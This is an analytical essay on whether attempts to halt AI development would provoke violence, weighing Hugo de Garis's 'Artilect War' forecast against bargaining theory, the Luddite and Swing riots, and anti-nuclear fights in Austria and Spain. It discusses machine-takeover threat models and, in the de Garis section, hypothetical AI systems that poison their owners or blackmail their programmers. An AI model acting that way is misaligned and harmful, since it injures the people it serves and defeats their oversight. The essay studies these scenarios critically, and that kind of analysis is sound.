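# Would Trying to Stop AI Lead to Violence?

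## The prediction of a war over AI and what it would take

Some people who write about artificial intelligence (AI) expect that a serious attempt to stop its development would lead to violence within or between countries. Most of those who want to stop it fear superintelligence, an AI system that outperforms humans in all strategically important fields, and their worst fear is that it would cause human extinction. Their opponents hope superintelligence will bring great wealth and knowledge, or think a hostile country will build it first if their own does not. Those who predict violence argue that, with so much at stake, whoever loses the vote or the negotiation will refuse to accept the result.

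The most detailed and bleakest version of this prediction comes from Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who spent the 1990s and 2000s trying to build artificial brains in Japan, Belgium, the United States and China. He expects humanity to fight a world war late in this century over whether to build machines far more intelligent than people, and expects it to kill billions. He outlined the core of the prediction in a 1989 essay, expanded it into a 2005 book, and condensed the book into a 2008 conference paper.

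### De Garis's road to war

De Garis calls these machines artilects, short for artificial intellects. His 2008 paper, *The Artilect War*, which shares its title with the book, starts by estimating raw speed. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons, each with roughly ten thousand connections, and each connection carries at most ten signals a second, for a total of up to ten thousand trillion signals a second. A computer the size of an asteroid, storing one bit on every atom, could in principle run a trillion trillion trillion times faster. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, de Garis (2001) admits that speed is not intelligence, but he thinks brain science will supply what else is needed within the century.

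De Garis sorts future humanity into three camps. Cosmists want to build artilects. Their belief is close to a religion: humans are a stepping stone to a higher form of life, and stopping at the human level would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale. Terrans want to prevent artilects from being built. A Terran only has to believe that nobody can rule out artilects killing people, and de Garis thinks that nobody can. He expects engineers to produce such complex machines by a kind of artificial evolution (change something at random, test it, keep what works), and engineers who work that way do not understand what they have made. Cyborgs want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their own brains. Some of them hope that this would end the conflict, since everyone could become an artilect together. De Garis thinks they would make it worse. Advanced circuitry the size of a grain of sugar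 would outcompute the brain around it so completely that Terrans would see a Cyborg as an artilect in human disguise, and they would fear their neighbors because they could no longer tell Cyborgs from ordinary people.

De Garis says he is a Cosmist in private and a Terran in public. He kept building artificial brains while warning people about what they would lead to.

In the 2008 paper, the conflict begins when people notice that their household robots are getting smarter with each model and catching up with humans. Alarm spreads from specialists to the general public, political parties form around the three positions, and the debate becomes hostile. Terrans then assassinate the heads of brain-building companies and burn or sabotage robot factories. Terran leaders decide they must act before artilects and advanced Cyborgs exist, because no human army could defeat them. They seize the world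 government that de Garis expects by the middle of the century and begin to exterminate Cosmists and Cyborgs. But the Cosmists, who have been reading Terran arguments for years, have armed themselves and immediately fight back. Both sides use late 21st-century weapons.

De Garis's *The Artilect War* (2001), an early draft of the book, has a longer and more political middle. A machine does serious harm. For example, a household robot poisons its owners, soldier robots run out of control, or a network of machines blackmails its programmers. The public demands action, and the United Nations tries to ban machines above a safe level of intelligence. A few countries hold out because their economies depend on the industry (he suggests Japan), and the others may impose an economic embargo on them. In countries with a ban, Cosmists lose their university posts, the authorities spy on them at home,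 and fanatics murder a few. Further accidents persuade the holdouts, until probably every country has adopted Terran policy.

The draft gets to a war only after all this, through an odd scenario. A secret society of Cosmists, using a mining company as cover, founds a colony of a few hundred people on an asteroid and works on artilects and a weapon that could devastate the earth. The Terrans find out and threaten to destroy the colony, and the colony threatens them back. De Garis labels everything from the secret society onward as speculation.

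In the draft, the world stops AI with a ban, an embargo and a lot of unpleasant policing, and the large-scale fighting comes later, against a handful of fugitives. A reader who finds the asteroid implausible is left with a story about a harsh but mostly successful prohibition. The 2008 paper replaces the ban with a coup and a purge, without explaining why governments that could have legislated did not. De Garis is also inconsistent about how sure he is. The draft calls a major war almost certain. The paper's abstract says that it will happen, the body says that it may, and in an interview with Bruno Bayley for Vice he said "very possibly".

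### What the argument assumes

The war de Garis predicts requires four things to be true at once. Both camps must treat the dispute as a matter of survival, or of something worth more than survival. The Terrans must be running out of time to win. Each side must expect the other to attack. Finally, opinion must divide more or less evenly, because a small band of Cosmists might hide from the rest of humanity but could hardly fight a war against it.

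De Garis says outright that a Terran who thinks billions of lives are in danger can talk himself into killing a few million people to save them. The Cosmist half of his prediction is harder to believe. It requires millions of people who understand that artilects might exterminate their own grandchildren, accept that risk, and will fight for the right to take it. Such people exist, and de Garis is one of them. But someone who builds AI because he expects it to turn out well would have the same reason to stop as everybody else if he became convinced that it would kill him. Two states that both want a province can't resolve their conflict this way, because no new fact about the province will make either of them want it less.

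The shrinking window depends on how fast the technology moves, and the war de Garis predicts would require decades of visible, frightening, but incomplete progress. He concedes in the draft that if machines improved themselves from roughly human level to far beyond it in a very short time, the debate would become irrelevant, because nobody would have had time to organize an army. If progress were very slow, there would be no panic and no reason to strike this year rather than next. He assumed progress would fall between these extremes, and he may be right, but his sense of timing has not been good. He told Danaylov (2012), in *Hugo de Garis on AI*, that the question of which species should dominate ought to be mainstream by 2014, partly because of a couple of Hollywood films.

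His third assumption is the soundest of the four. If the Terrans must strike before a certain date, the Cosmists can work out the date too and will arm, which gives the Terrans another reason to hurry. Neither side has to be stupid or bloodthirsty for this to happen, and political scientists have studied the same dynamic between states for decades.

De Garis's only evidence for the even split is a show of hands. At the end of his talks he asks the audience whether humanity should build artilects even though they might one day choose to exterminate us. He had expected about one in ten to say yes, but the votes came out around 50/50, 60/40 or 40/60, and he concludes that the issue will divide people bitterly. But people who come to a lecture about godlike machines don't represent the public, and they voted just after hearing a man who longs to build such machines describe them for an hour.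 Raising a hand also commits them to nothing. De Garis reports that most of his listeners felt deeply torn, as he does, and people who feel torn are not eager to fight.

Besides, he does not seem to believe the figure himself. The draft says that most people will side with the Terrans when they have to choose, because fear is stronger than awe. If so, the likely result is a ban with broad support. Even a true 50/50 split would be weak evidence that war is coming, since electorates often divide nearly in half over things they care about, and in most countries the losers accept the result and prepare for the next election.

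De Garis gets his figure of billions of dead by extending a graph of war deaths to the end of this century. He plots the Napoleonic wars at 1 million deaths, the First World War at 20 million and the Second at 50 to 100 million. These three hand-picked points leave out the Taiping Rebellion, a Chinese civil war of the 1850s and 1860s that killed about 20 million people, as many as he gives for the First World War. The trend has not held since 1945, as no later war has come anywhere near the toll of the Second World War, although weapons have become far deadlier. He also cites as support the number of people who died for political reasons in the 20th century, which he gives as 200 million in one text and 300 million in another.

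A deeper problem is that the graph can show, at best, how many people a major war would kill, not that a quarrel about AI would cause one. De Garis himself calls billions the characteristic number for any major war of that period, and a nuclear war over Kashmir would fit his curve equally well.

### The critics

Most of the early replies disputed a related idea, that machines will take over. Malcolm (2000), in *Why robots won't rule the world*, collected arguments against it on a web page, said he was surprised that so many educated people took it seriously, and called it "silly". Whitby (2000), in *The supposed inevitability of robot domination*, was more patient. He granted that a takeover is possible in principle but objected that de Garis and others treated it as inevitable. He argued that the cleverest people have never ruled human societies, so there is little reason to think the cleverest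 machines would. Machines would also need a motive to seek power over humans, which people who predict a takeover mostly take for granted.

De Garis could accept all of this and still predict a war. He expects it to break out between humans before anyone has built an artilect, and it requires only that enough people fear a takeover, rightly or wrongly. He told Bayley that he rejects the film scenario of humans against machines because people would become alarmed first. If Malcolm and Whitby persuaded the public, there would be fewer Terrans and war would be less likely. But in 2026 the fear of superintelligence is far more widespread than when they wrote, including among people who build AI for a living, which makes the word "silly" harder to defend.

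One of Whitby's objections does apply to the prediction of war. He says the people who make such predictions ignore how power works in human societies, and the 2008 paper is a fair example. Its scenario moves from political parties to assassinations to a global purge without anyone arresting the assassins, passing a law, winning an election or buying off an opponent. Whitby expects engineers, companies and governments to make choices that avoid a takeover, and asks for "a little more reason" in the debate. He is open about having an interest of his own. He worries that lurid forecasts help people who want the law to restrict or prohibit AI research.

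Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, offers a competing forecast. In Whitby's account, Warwick holds that intelligence brings power, that machines will soon have far more intelligence than people, and that they will therefore dominate us. On this view, humans lose to the machines without first fighting a great war among themselves. Which of the two men is closer again depends on whether the public becomes frightened early enough to act.

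Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor and futurist, argued the optimistic side against de Garis in a BBC program. Kurzweil has long held that people will merge with their machines, and if nearly everyone did, there would be no clear line between two camps. De Garis finds this hope naive because people would change at very different speeds and millions would refuse to change at all. He is probably right about that, but those who refuse would not necessarily turn to violence. People mostly just complain about neighbors whose way of life appalls them.

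In *Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Robert Geraci (2008) finds in popular books on robotics and AI the main elements of early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world: a feeling of not belonging in the present world, a longing for a new and heavenly one, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. He later read de Garis's book as an apocalypse of this type. De Garis himself calls Cosmism a religion for scientists and describes artilects as gods. The resemblance doesn't show that his forecast is wrong, but stories of this kind conventionally lead to a final battle. De Garis writes that he has lain awake looking for a way out and found none, and he may have mistaken this convention for a fact about the world.

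### Four levels of violence, three sources of force

A violent confrontation over AI, meaning any use of force over whether anyone builds it, can happen at four levels, so whether there will be a war is too broad a question to assess against the evidence. De Garis's story includes nearly all four.

| Level | Meaning | In de Garis's story |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated attack | One person or a small group commits a single act | Terrans murder a company head or burn a factory |
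| Campaign of sabotage | An organized group, or the agents of a state, strike again and again | Terran hate groups go after the brain-building companies |
| Limited military strike | A state's armed forces hit chosen targets and then stop | Almost absent; the nearest thing is the threat to destroy the asteroid colony |
| War | Organized fighting with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year, the usual research threshold | First strike, counterattack, billions dead |

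The levels have different requirements. An isolated attack takes one angry person and a bottle of petrol, and among hundreds of millions of people who dislike a technology there will nearly always be one such person, as the 2026 attacks in the United States have shown. A campaign takes recruits, money, discipline and neighbors who do not call the police. A limited strike takes a government that considers the target worth the risk of retaliation and has aircraft, missiles or saboteurs that can reach it. War takes two organized sides that both keep fighting after the first exchange. A conflict could be a million times smaller than the war de Garis has in mind and still meet the research threshold for war.

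He mostly assumes that violence at one level would escalate to a higher one. Suppose that violence at each level leads to the next one time in five. An isolated attack would then grow into a war, three steps up, once in 125 cases. The real odds are unknown and surely differ from step to step, but evidence that isolated attacks would happen is only weak evidence that a war would. States can also start at a higher level. A government could bomb a foreign laboratory without any arson coming first, and a wave of arson would not give anyone the means to carry out an airstrike.

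Who uses the force matters just as much. Opponents of AI may attack the people and buildings that produce it. A state, or a firm with its guards, may use force against those opponents, for instance when police break up a blockade. Because much of this force is lawful, it is left out of stories in which violence is something radicals do. Rival states may also use force against each other. De Garis does not separate these cases. His Terrans begin as vigilantes and end up commanding a world government, which uses state force against builders who defy a ban.

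The three sources can also reach different targets. De Garis feared in 2001 that people might one day build artilects in a basement, in which case democracies could enforce a ban only by spying on everyone. In 2026, companies train the most advanced AI in very large data centers that draw as much electricity as a city. Because these data centers are hard to hide, it is easier both to enforce a ban and to plan an attack on them.

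### Why two sides might fight when a deal would suit both

The political scientist James Fearon argued in his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* that because fighting destroys lives and wealth, there should always be some settlement that both sides prefer to it. Anyone who predicts or explains a war therefore has to explain why the two sides would not reach that settlement. Fearon gave three reasons why even sensible leaders could fail to do so. Each side may hide or exaggerate its strength, so that the other misjudges it. The thing they are fighting over may be impossible to divide. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a deal, but one of them will grow stronger and the other cannot trust it to keep the deal after that.

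De Garis relies on indivisibility, saying that the decision is binary because we either build artilects or we don't. Yet in his own draft the United Nations proposes a compromise, a cap on machine intelligence. Robert Powell pointed out in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that even where no compromise exists, the sides could toss a coin weighted to match their chances in a war, and both would avoid the losses of fighting. The obstacle is that the loser may not honor the result. Powell therefore treats indivisibility as a commitment problem too, and he finds that a large, rapid shift in power lies behind many of the other commitment problems.

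In a simple example, two states, A and B, divide 100 a year for ten years, 1,000 in all. Either can start a war, in which each side loses 10 and the winner takes everything that remains. If the odds are even, each state can expect 490 from a war at the start, which is 500 minus the 10 lost in fighting. Together they would lose 20, so any lasting deal that gives A between 490 and 510, and B the rest, leaves both states at least as well off as a war would.

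Now suppose both know that A's chance of winning will drop to 10% next year, because B is about to finish a decisive weapon. Nine years, worth 900 in total, will then remain. War next year would be worth 80 to A (10% of 900, minus 10) and 800 to B (90% of 900, minus 10). B will therefore insist on at least 800 over those nine years, which leaves A with between 80 and 100. Even if B gives A all 100 this year, peace is worth at most 200 to A. War today is worth 490 to A, so A attacks.

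Neither state is greedy or deluded here. B would willingly promise A half of everything for ten years, since that would leave B with 500, compared with 490 from a war today. But A knows that next year B will have the weapon and no reason to keep the promise. A therefore launches a preventive attack, which is meant to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage and is made when the rival is not about to attack. The Terran first strike in de Garis's story is also a preventive attack. If the weapon is replaced with superintelligence, the example describes a fear that governments could have about each other.

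In the same example, B can avert war if A's decline is slow or fighting is destructive enough. If A's chances fall only to 45% instead of 10%, A can count on at least 395 from the last nine years. B can add up to 100 this year, for a total of 495, which is more than the 490 A would get from war. B can compensate A for a slow decline as it happens. B can also avert war if A's chances still fall to 10% but each side would lose 400 from fighting instead of 10, as between states that could ruin each other. War now is then worth 100 to A, which B can match by giving up its share for a single year. A preventive war therefore requires a shift in power that is big, fast and visible in advance, and an attack whose losses the attacker can bear.

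A government can also make a bargain easier to trust by enforcing it. Fearon and Powell write mostly about states, which have no one above them to do this. Inside a country with working courts and police, a company that signs away the right to build something can be sued, raided or shut down if it cheats, so its opponents do not need to trust it. The lack of enforcement is therefore more dangerous between states than between citizens, unless the citizens have stopped believing that their government will enforce anything. De Garis writes mainly about a war between ideological camps under a world government, where this problem is weakest.

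States can avoid this war by agreeing to prevent the shift in power itself. If A and B agree that neither will finish the weapon, and inspectors can see whether either is trying, A's odds stay even and the bargain worth 490 to 510 is available again. B gives up a lot by agreeing, since it could expect at least 800 if it reached next year unharmed, so it will sign only if it believes A would otherwise attack. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the idea that states deter each other from seizing AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the attempt, relies on a threat of this sort. Even with a deal in place, B will cheat if it thinks the inspectors would miss it.

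## English machine-breakers, 1811 to 1832

In early 19th-century England, workers wrecked hundreds of machines in two campaigns. Neither grew into a war, whereas De Garis imagines attacks on robot factories growing into a world war. The Luddites, textile workers who claimed to follow a mythical General Ludd, began the first campaign in 1811. In 1830, farm laborers across the south and east smashed threshing machines in the name of a fictional Captain Swing.

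### The Luddites

The first attacks came from framework knitters, who made stockings on hand-operated frames around Nottingham. They objected to the practices of the hosiers, the merchants who controlled the trade, rather than to the frame itself, which was about two centuries old. Hosiers hired people who had served no apprenticeship, paid workers in goods instead of cash, and used extra-wide frames to make cheap, poor-quality stockings.

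Textile workers had already tried legal routes, as the historian Carl Griffin recounts in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*. A society of 3,000 Gloucestershire weavers campaigned to extend an old law against unapprenticed labor, but Parliament repealed it in 1809. Mass petitions, one with a reported 130,000 signatures, achieved little. When weavers held mass meetings in Manchester, the authorities sent in the military, and two weavers were shot dead. Parliament had also banned workers from bargaining collectively over wages in 1799 and 1800.

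In the first protest, in February and early March 1811, knitters in the village of Arnold did not break any frames. They entered workshops, removed wires from the frames, and left the wires in churches, to be held until the hosiers agreed to fair terms. The hosiers refused. On March 11, magistrates dispersed a crowd of knitters in Nottingham, and that night some of them destroyed about 60 frames at Arnold. A promise of better rates calmed the knitters for a while, but then trade worsened and hosiers brought in more wide frames. In November, a group attacked the house of a hosier named Hollingworth. A gunshot killed one of the attackers, but the others forced their way in and broke every wide frame, leaving the standard ones alone.

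Local officials and hosiers offered £2,000 in rewards for information. The government sent troops, and in March 1812 Parliament raised the maximum penalty for frame-breaking from 14 years' transportation (removal to a penal colony) to death. Griffin judges both measures ineffective, since the attacks continued into March. By then the campaign had spread north.

In Yorkshire the wreckers were croppers, skilled men who trimmed the surface of woolen cloth by hand, and the shearing frame threatened to replace them. Within two weeks of the first attacks around Leeds, croppers had smashed or owners had disabled most of the frames outside the largest mills. So the croppers moved on to the large mills. On April 9 about 300 men wrecked Joseph Foster's mill at Horbury. A few nights later they attacked William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds, where soldiers and armed workers were waiting and shot two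 of the attackers dead.

The croppers then decided to kill the owners. Cartwright survived an attempt on his life, but on April 28 they shot dead another mill owner, William Horsfall, on his way home from Huddersfield market. After that they raided houses for weapons, and there were reports of secret oaths and military drill.

In Lancashire and Cheshire, where power looms were the main target, machine-breaking merged with riots over food prices. Defenders of a mill at Middleton fired into a crowd and killed several people.

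Fear of the Luddites spread further than their attacks did. Katrina Navickas's *Luddism, Incendiarism, and the Defence of Rural 'Task-scapes' in 1812* draws on the diary of Matthew Tomlinson, who farmed a mile and a half from the Horbury mill. His neighbors took down their threshing machines because of a rumor that the Luddites would attack those next. Tomlinson thought that taking them down would only put the idea into people's heads, but he still loaded a gun and guarded his grain stacks until nearly one in the morning. Nobody came that night, but two weeks later someone burned a threshing machine about six miles away.

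The government eventually deployed 12,000 troops. *The machine breakers* (Hobsbawm, 1952) notes that this was more than Wellington took to fight Napoleon's armies in Spain and Portugal in 1808. In January 1813, 17 men convicted by a special court at York were hanged, three of them for Horsfall's murder. The organized campaign was over, though isolated attacks continued until 1816.

### Captain Swing

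Threshing, or beating grain out of its husks, was the main winter work on English farms and provided up to half of a laborer's winter income. A horse-driven threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive.

On August 24, 1830, about two dozen men destroyed a machine at Wingmore in Kent. They had warned local farmers and spared those who stopped using their machines. The magistrates took a month to meet. The court could have transported the men for seven years but gave them four days in jail. Griffin argues that laborers elsewhere took this as a sign that the men had been in the right. By December the riots had reached most of southern England and East Anglia. Crowds also demanded higher wages and better poor relief, and some made farmers pay them for breaking the machines. Small farmers often supported them in return for help getting church tithes reduced.

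The number of riots depends on what historians count. *The violent Captain Swing?* cites Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé's total of 1,475 incidents in 36 counties. A later count, which covers 1830 to 1832 and includes arson, comes to more than 3,000 in 45 counties. In the second half of 1830 alone, rioters attacked 514 threshing machines.

Courts heard 1,976 cases. According to the encyclopedia entry *Captain Swing*, they sentenced 252 people to death, of whom 19 were executed, all but three for arson. They sentenced another 505 to transportation, of whom 481 sailed, and jailed 644. William Packman, aged 20, and Henry Packman, aged 18, were hanged on Christmas Eve 1830 for burning a barn. The jury had recommended mercy, but the judge refused, according to Age of Revolution's *Captain Swing and the last great rising of agricultural labourers*.

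### Did the machines cause the riots?

The harvest was also poor in 1830, and news arrived of revolution in France. Many laborers had already lost their grazing when landowners enclosed common land, and the system of poor relief was under strain. Machines may have been the main cause of the riots or only a convenient target.

The economists Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth collected data on 9,674 parishes for *Rage against the Machines* (2020). To locate threshing machines, they read official surveys of agriculture and searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 for advertisements, such as notices of farms for sale with a machine included. They took their data on riots from court records and newspaper reports that other researchers had compiled. The chance of a riot was 13.6% in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1% in parishes with at least one.

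That comparison alone could mislead. Farmers who expected trouble may have decided not to buy a machine, which would make the effect of machines on riots look smaller than it was. Or some other feature of a parish could have made both machines and riots more likely.

Caprettini and Voth therefore looked for something that influenced where farmers bought machines but had no other connection with rioting, and chose soil. Wheat was the only grain that early machines could thresh at a profit. Heavy clay in Britain was hard to work, so farmers tended to grow wheat on lighter land. Parishes entirely on heavy soil had on average 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than otherwise similar parishes with no heavy soil. If soil affected riots only through machines, dividing 0.218 by 0.034 gives the effect of one machine, about 6.4 extra riots over three years. Allowing for regional differences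 raises this to 6.6.

Those numbers look too large, given that the average parish had 0.31 riots. The most likely reason is that the data omit most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but newspaper advertisements had mentioned a machine in only 36 of them. If the same share of machines is missing everywhere, the true gap in machines between heavy and light soil was about nine times 0.034, and each machine accounts for roughly 0.7 riots, which is still more than twice the parish average.

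Soil might also have affected riots in other ways, for instance because wheat farms needed a lot of labor in some months and little in others. Caprettini and Voth found that parishes on light soil were not already more unruly before 1830. But they found only 679 earlier incidents in seven decades, so they could easily have missed a modest difference. Their conclusion that machines caused part of the unrest is convincing, but their estimate of the exact size of the effect is not.

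The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing town as in the more distant half, presumably because people who lost their winter work could move to town and find jobs. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land. Caprettini and Voth call both results suggestive, because the soil method does not work on the smaller samples.

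The presence of machines explains where people rioted better than it explains when. Griffin points out that one Sussex farm had installed a thresher almost 40 years before rioters attacked machines in that area, and that the big waves of machine-breaking coincided with slumps. Even among parishes with a recorded machine, about three in four had no riot.

### Bargaining or hatred of machines

In a 1952 essay, Hobsbawm called much machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot", challenging the then common view of machine-breakers as desperate people lashing out at progress. Knitters worked in scattered cottages and had no strike fund, so strikes were hard to hold together. They often rented their frames from the hosiers, so breaking a frame cost the hosier money, and it was certain to stop work. In 1814 the town clerk of Nottingham wrote that destroying frames was perhaps the knitters' most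 effective way to coerce firms that owned their frames.

Hobsbawm accepted that some workers attacked machines because the machines took their jobs, but he thought such attacks were rarer than people believed and usually selective. Lancashire rioters in 1778–80 destroyed large spinning machines that only a factory could use and spared those with 24 spindles or fewer, which fitted in a cottage.

Later historians have accepted much of this account and disputed the rest. Hobsbawm thought machine-breaking belonged to a time when unions hardly existed, but Griffin cites Wiltshire cloth workers who had a form of union in 1802 and still wrecked mills. Navickas objects to fitting the Luddites into any single story, whether about class or the rise of trade unions, and stresses local customs and grievances.

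The evidence for bargaining is strongest in Nottinghamshire, where the knitters took hostages before they broke anything and spared the standard frames. It is weaker in Yorkshire, where a better wage could not have saved the croppers' trade from the shearing frame, and the croppers turned to murder. Their dispute was closer to the indivisible kind de Garis describes, and it became the most violent, but one county is weak evidence for a general rule.

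### Why neither campaign became a war

Both campaigns count as sabotage on the four-level scale. Luddite deaths number in the dozens, even including executions, which is far below the threshold for war. In each campaign, the authorities executed more people than the machine-breakers killed.

Most machine-breakers wanted things that a local employer or magistrate could grant. Where hosiers raised their rates of pay, the attacks stopped for a time, and in northwest Wiltshire early increases in wages and poor relief seem to have kept the Swing riots milder. Some rioters had larger ambitions. One Kent machine-breaker reportedly said that the parsons would be next and that in the third year they would "make war upon the Statesmen", but he had no organization that could have done it. The historian Peter Jones, whom Griffin quotes, compares the Swing riots to pebbles dropped in a pond, each with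 its own local meaning and ripples that overlapped.

The Luddites had no army on their side. Britain was at war with France in 1812, but no foreign government armed them, and the troops sent against them obeyed orders.

The elite split over machines and wages, but not in a way that could start a civil war, because those who sympathized with the rioters did not want to overthrow the government. In Nottinghamshire, according to Hobsbawm, nobody denounced any Luddites, although plenty of small masters must have known who broke their frames. During the Swing riots, some farmers left their machines outside for the crowd to destroy. Lord Melbourne, the minister responsible for public order, had to reprimand magistrates because so many had advised farmers to give up their machines. The riots could have become much more dangerous if some of these sympathizers had commanded regiments and wanted power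 for themselves.

Repression ended both campaigns, but light and harsh punishments each sometimes led to more unrest. In Kent, jailing laborers for only four days encouraged others to imitate them. In Yorkshire, armed defense of a mill was followed by an assassination, and in 1830 harsh sentences provoked reprisals in some districts. Large numbers of soldiers and volunteer constables were effective, filling the jails within weeks. A government that punishes a few saboteurs harshly but has too few police may anger people without deterring them.

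### Did they slow the machines?

The Luddites delayed mechanization in a few places at most. The large factories survived, and mechanized production kept growing. Earlier machine-breakers were sometimes more successful. Somerset rioters kept spinning machines out of wide use until the late 1780s, and after the attacks of 1802 most Wiltshire mill owners waited several years before adopting the new cloth-finishing machines.

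The farm laborers, who were poorer and less organized, achieved more. Griffin finds that in many districts threshing machines did not return to general use until the start of the 1840s, and he calls this arguably Swing's greatest success. Farmers who replaced a broken machine risked having their barns burned. Hobsbawm also thought the laborers were the most effective machine-breakers, although they soon lost the wage increases they had won.

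An early working paper version of Caprettini and Voth's *Rage Against the Machines* made the stronger claim that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in areas where people had rioted. The 2020 article leaves this out, so the claim deserves less weight than their findings on the causes of the riots.

Hobsbawm admitted he could not tell how much of the delay was due to the rioters and how much to the farmers, many of whom had never been keen on the machines. Threshing by hand was cheap because so many men were out of work, and the local poor rate had to support idle laborers. The radical journalist William Cobbett claimed in 1831 that the machines were not even profitable. A farmer with so little to gain might well give up his machine after one threatening letter. Cotton manufacturers had far more to gain, and they hired guards and called for troops. Companies that train advanced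 AI are much more like the cotton manufacturers. Sabotage on the scale of 1830 would probably make them spend more on security and do little to make them stop.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

People on both sides of the argument over AI now invoke the Luddites. NPR's *Get with the times — here's what a 'Luddite' means today* (2026) quotes the investor and White House adviser David Friedberg, who dismissed the fear that AI will destroy jobs as "a Luddite idea". It also quotes the journalist Brian Merchant, who calls himself a Luddite and says the original Luddites opposed using technology to exploit people. Merchant's account is closer to what historians have found, at least about the Nottinghamshire knitters.

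The comparison with AI works best for job losses. In an American Economic Association summary of his study, Voth says that governments need to support people who lose work to machines, or unrest becomes much more likely. According to the study, fast, regionally concentrated job losses can lead to violence, but this has been rare in recent times because new machines have usually displaced small groups gradually and often created skilled jobs as well. If AI removed the main income of whole towns within a few years, the Swing riots would be a reasonable guide to what might follow.

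Skai's *Η βίαιη αντίδραση στην τεχνητή νοημοσύνη δεν είναι λουδιτισμός* ("The violent reaction to artificial intelligence is not Luddism"), an April 2026 opinion piece, argues that the Luddites turned to sabotage because wage bargaining was illegal, whereas Americans can go to legislatures, courts and regulators. The history mostly supports this, since machine-breaking in Nottingham followed failed appeals to Parliament in both 1778 and 1811. But for these legal routes to prevent violence, people must also believe they work. The same piece cites a Pew Research Center survey in which only 44% of Americans trusted their institutions to regulate AI effectively.

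Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, prefers a later comparison in *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He says that the last time technology changed this fast, around 1900, society took about 50 years "and two world wars" to adjust. He is right that institutions adapted slowly, but neither world war was fought over whether to allow a technology.

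The comparison fits the campaign to stop superintelligence much less well. The Luddites feared for their wages and trades, whereas the man accused of firebombing the home of OpenAI's chief executive in April 2026 had allegedly predicted that AI would cause human extinction. A hosier could end a dispute by paying the old rate, but no payment would satisfy someone who expects the product to kill everyone. Such a person also gains little from destroying one company's machines if its competitors carry on, while a knitter benefited from winning better terms from even a single hosier.

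In 1812 and 1830 the government defended the owners of the machines against people who had no vote. If a government banned superintelligence, its police would instead act against the builders, who have far more money and political influence than any framework knitter had, but also much more to lose by breaking the law.

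## Nuclear power: halted by a vote in Austria and amid killings in Spain

Unlike the English machine-breakers, Austrians who opposed nuclear power in the 1970s could vote, and in 1978 they used their votes to stop a finished plant at Zwentendorf from opening. In the same years, more than 100,000 people marched against a plant under construction at Lemóniz, in the Basque Country of northern Spain. That plant never ran either, but the armed separatist group ETA killed three of the plant's workers and two of its senior engineers before the Spanish government abandoned the project.

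### Zwentendorf

Austria's parliament unanimously ordered the country's first nuclear plant. Construction began in April 1972 at Zwentendorf, on the Danube about 30 kilometers upstream from Vienna, and two more plants were supposed to follow. The reactor would have supplied roughly a tenth of Austria's electricity.

In 1976 the government started a campaign to teach citizens about the benefits and safety of nuclear power. The campaign set off a public argument, and by 1977 large crowds were demonstrating against the plant. The opponents included traditional conservatives, left-wing utopians, conservationists and skeptical engineers. They worked through a single national platform and published a small brochure and a newspaper, paid for with money from members and sales.

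On November 5, 1978, Austrians rejected a law that would have allowed nuclear power, by 1,606,777 votes to 1,576,709, or 50.47% to 49.53%, on a turnout of 64%. Vorarlberg, the westernmost state, voted 85% against and tipped the result. Six weeks later, parliament banned nuclear fission as a source of electricity until 1998. Austria's nuclear plant had cost about 5.2 billion schillings, or €1.4 billion after adjusting for inflation, and never sold any power. The industry later built a coal and gas plant nearby, where it could use the existing power lines. Some politicians tried to reverse the ban but lost heart after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, and in 1997 parliament voted unanimously to keep the country free of nuclear power.

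De Garis expects an evenly divided public to end up at war. Austria was more evenly divided than his lecture audiences, since the plant would have opened if about 15,000 voters had changed their minds. The plant's supporters had a finished reactor and the government's backing, yet they accepted the result. Losing was bearable because Austria could get its electricity elsewhere and they could keep trying to change the law. Nobody knows what the plant's opponents would have done if they had lost by 30,000 votes.

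### Lemóniz

Spain's nuclear program began under the dictator Francisco Franco, when nobody could openly oppose it. By the mid-1970s, the government and the power companies planned to have about 22,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 1985, enough for around half the country's electricity. In 1972 the utility Iberduero started building two 930-megawatt reactors at Lemóniz, on the coast near Bilbao.

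The first big Basque dispute was over another site, Deba, and involved no violence. *Antinucleares y nacionalistas* (López Romo and Lanero Táboas, 2011) describes how residents formed a committee in 1974, while Franco was still alive. They printed stickers, held talks and wrote to newspapers about radiation leaks, fish stocks and the price of farmland. The town councils and the provincial government, none of them democratically elected, advised against the plant, and Iberduero dropped it.

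Construction at Lemóniz had begun before opponents formed a commission in May 1976. By July the commission had collected 150,000 signatures, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, a collection of case studies at Swarthmore College. In the middle of 1977, more than 150,000 people marched in Bilbao. In February 1978, over a thousand people filled a church to hear nuclear engineers and opponents debate for two hours.

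ETA, which wanted an independent Basque state, planted its first bomb at the Lemoniz site in June 1977. That December, the Civil Guard, Spain's militarized police, shot an ETA member who was trying to break in. He died a month later, according to the Auñamendi Encyclopedia's *Lemoniz Nuclear Power Plant*. In March 1978 a bomb killed two workers. *25 Years Ago*, published by the anti-nuclear network WISE, says that site workers had smuggled in the dynamite a little at a time and that the authorities had ignored precise warnings. In June 1979 a Civil Guard officer shot dead a woman after an anti-nuclear demonstration at Tudela, in neighboring Navarre. Later that month, another bomb at Lemoniz killed a third worker.

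On January 29, 1981, ETA kidnapped the plant's chief engineer, José María Ryan, and gave Iberduero a week to demolish the plant. Thousands demonstrated in Bilbao for his release, but ETA killed him. The Basque Country responded with a general strike, the first against ETA, according to the Auñamendi Encyclopedia. Iberduero suspended work, and ETA warned the senior technicians not to go back.

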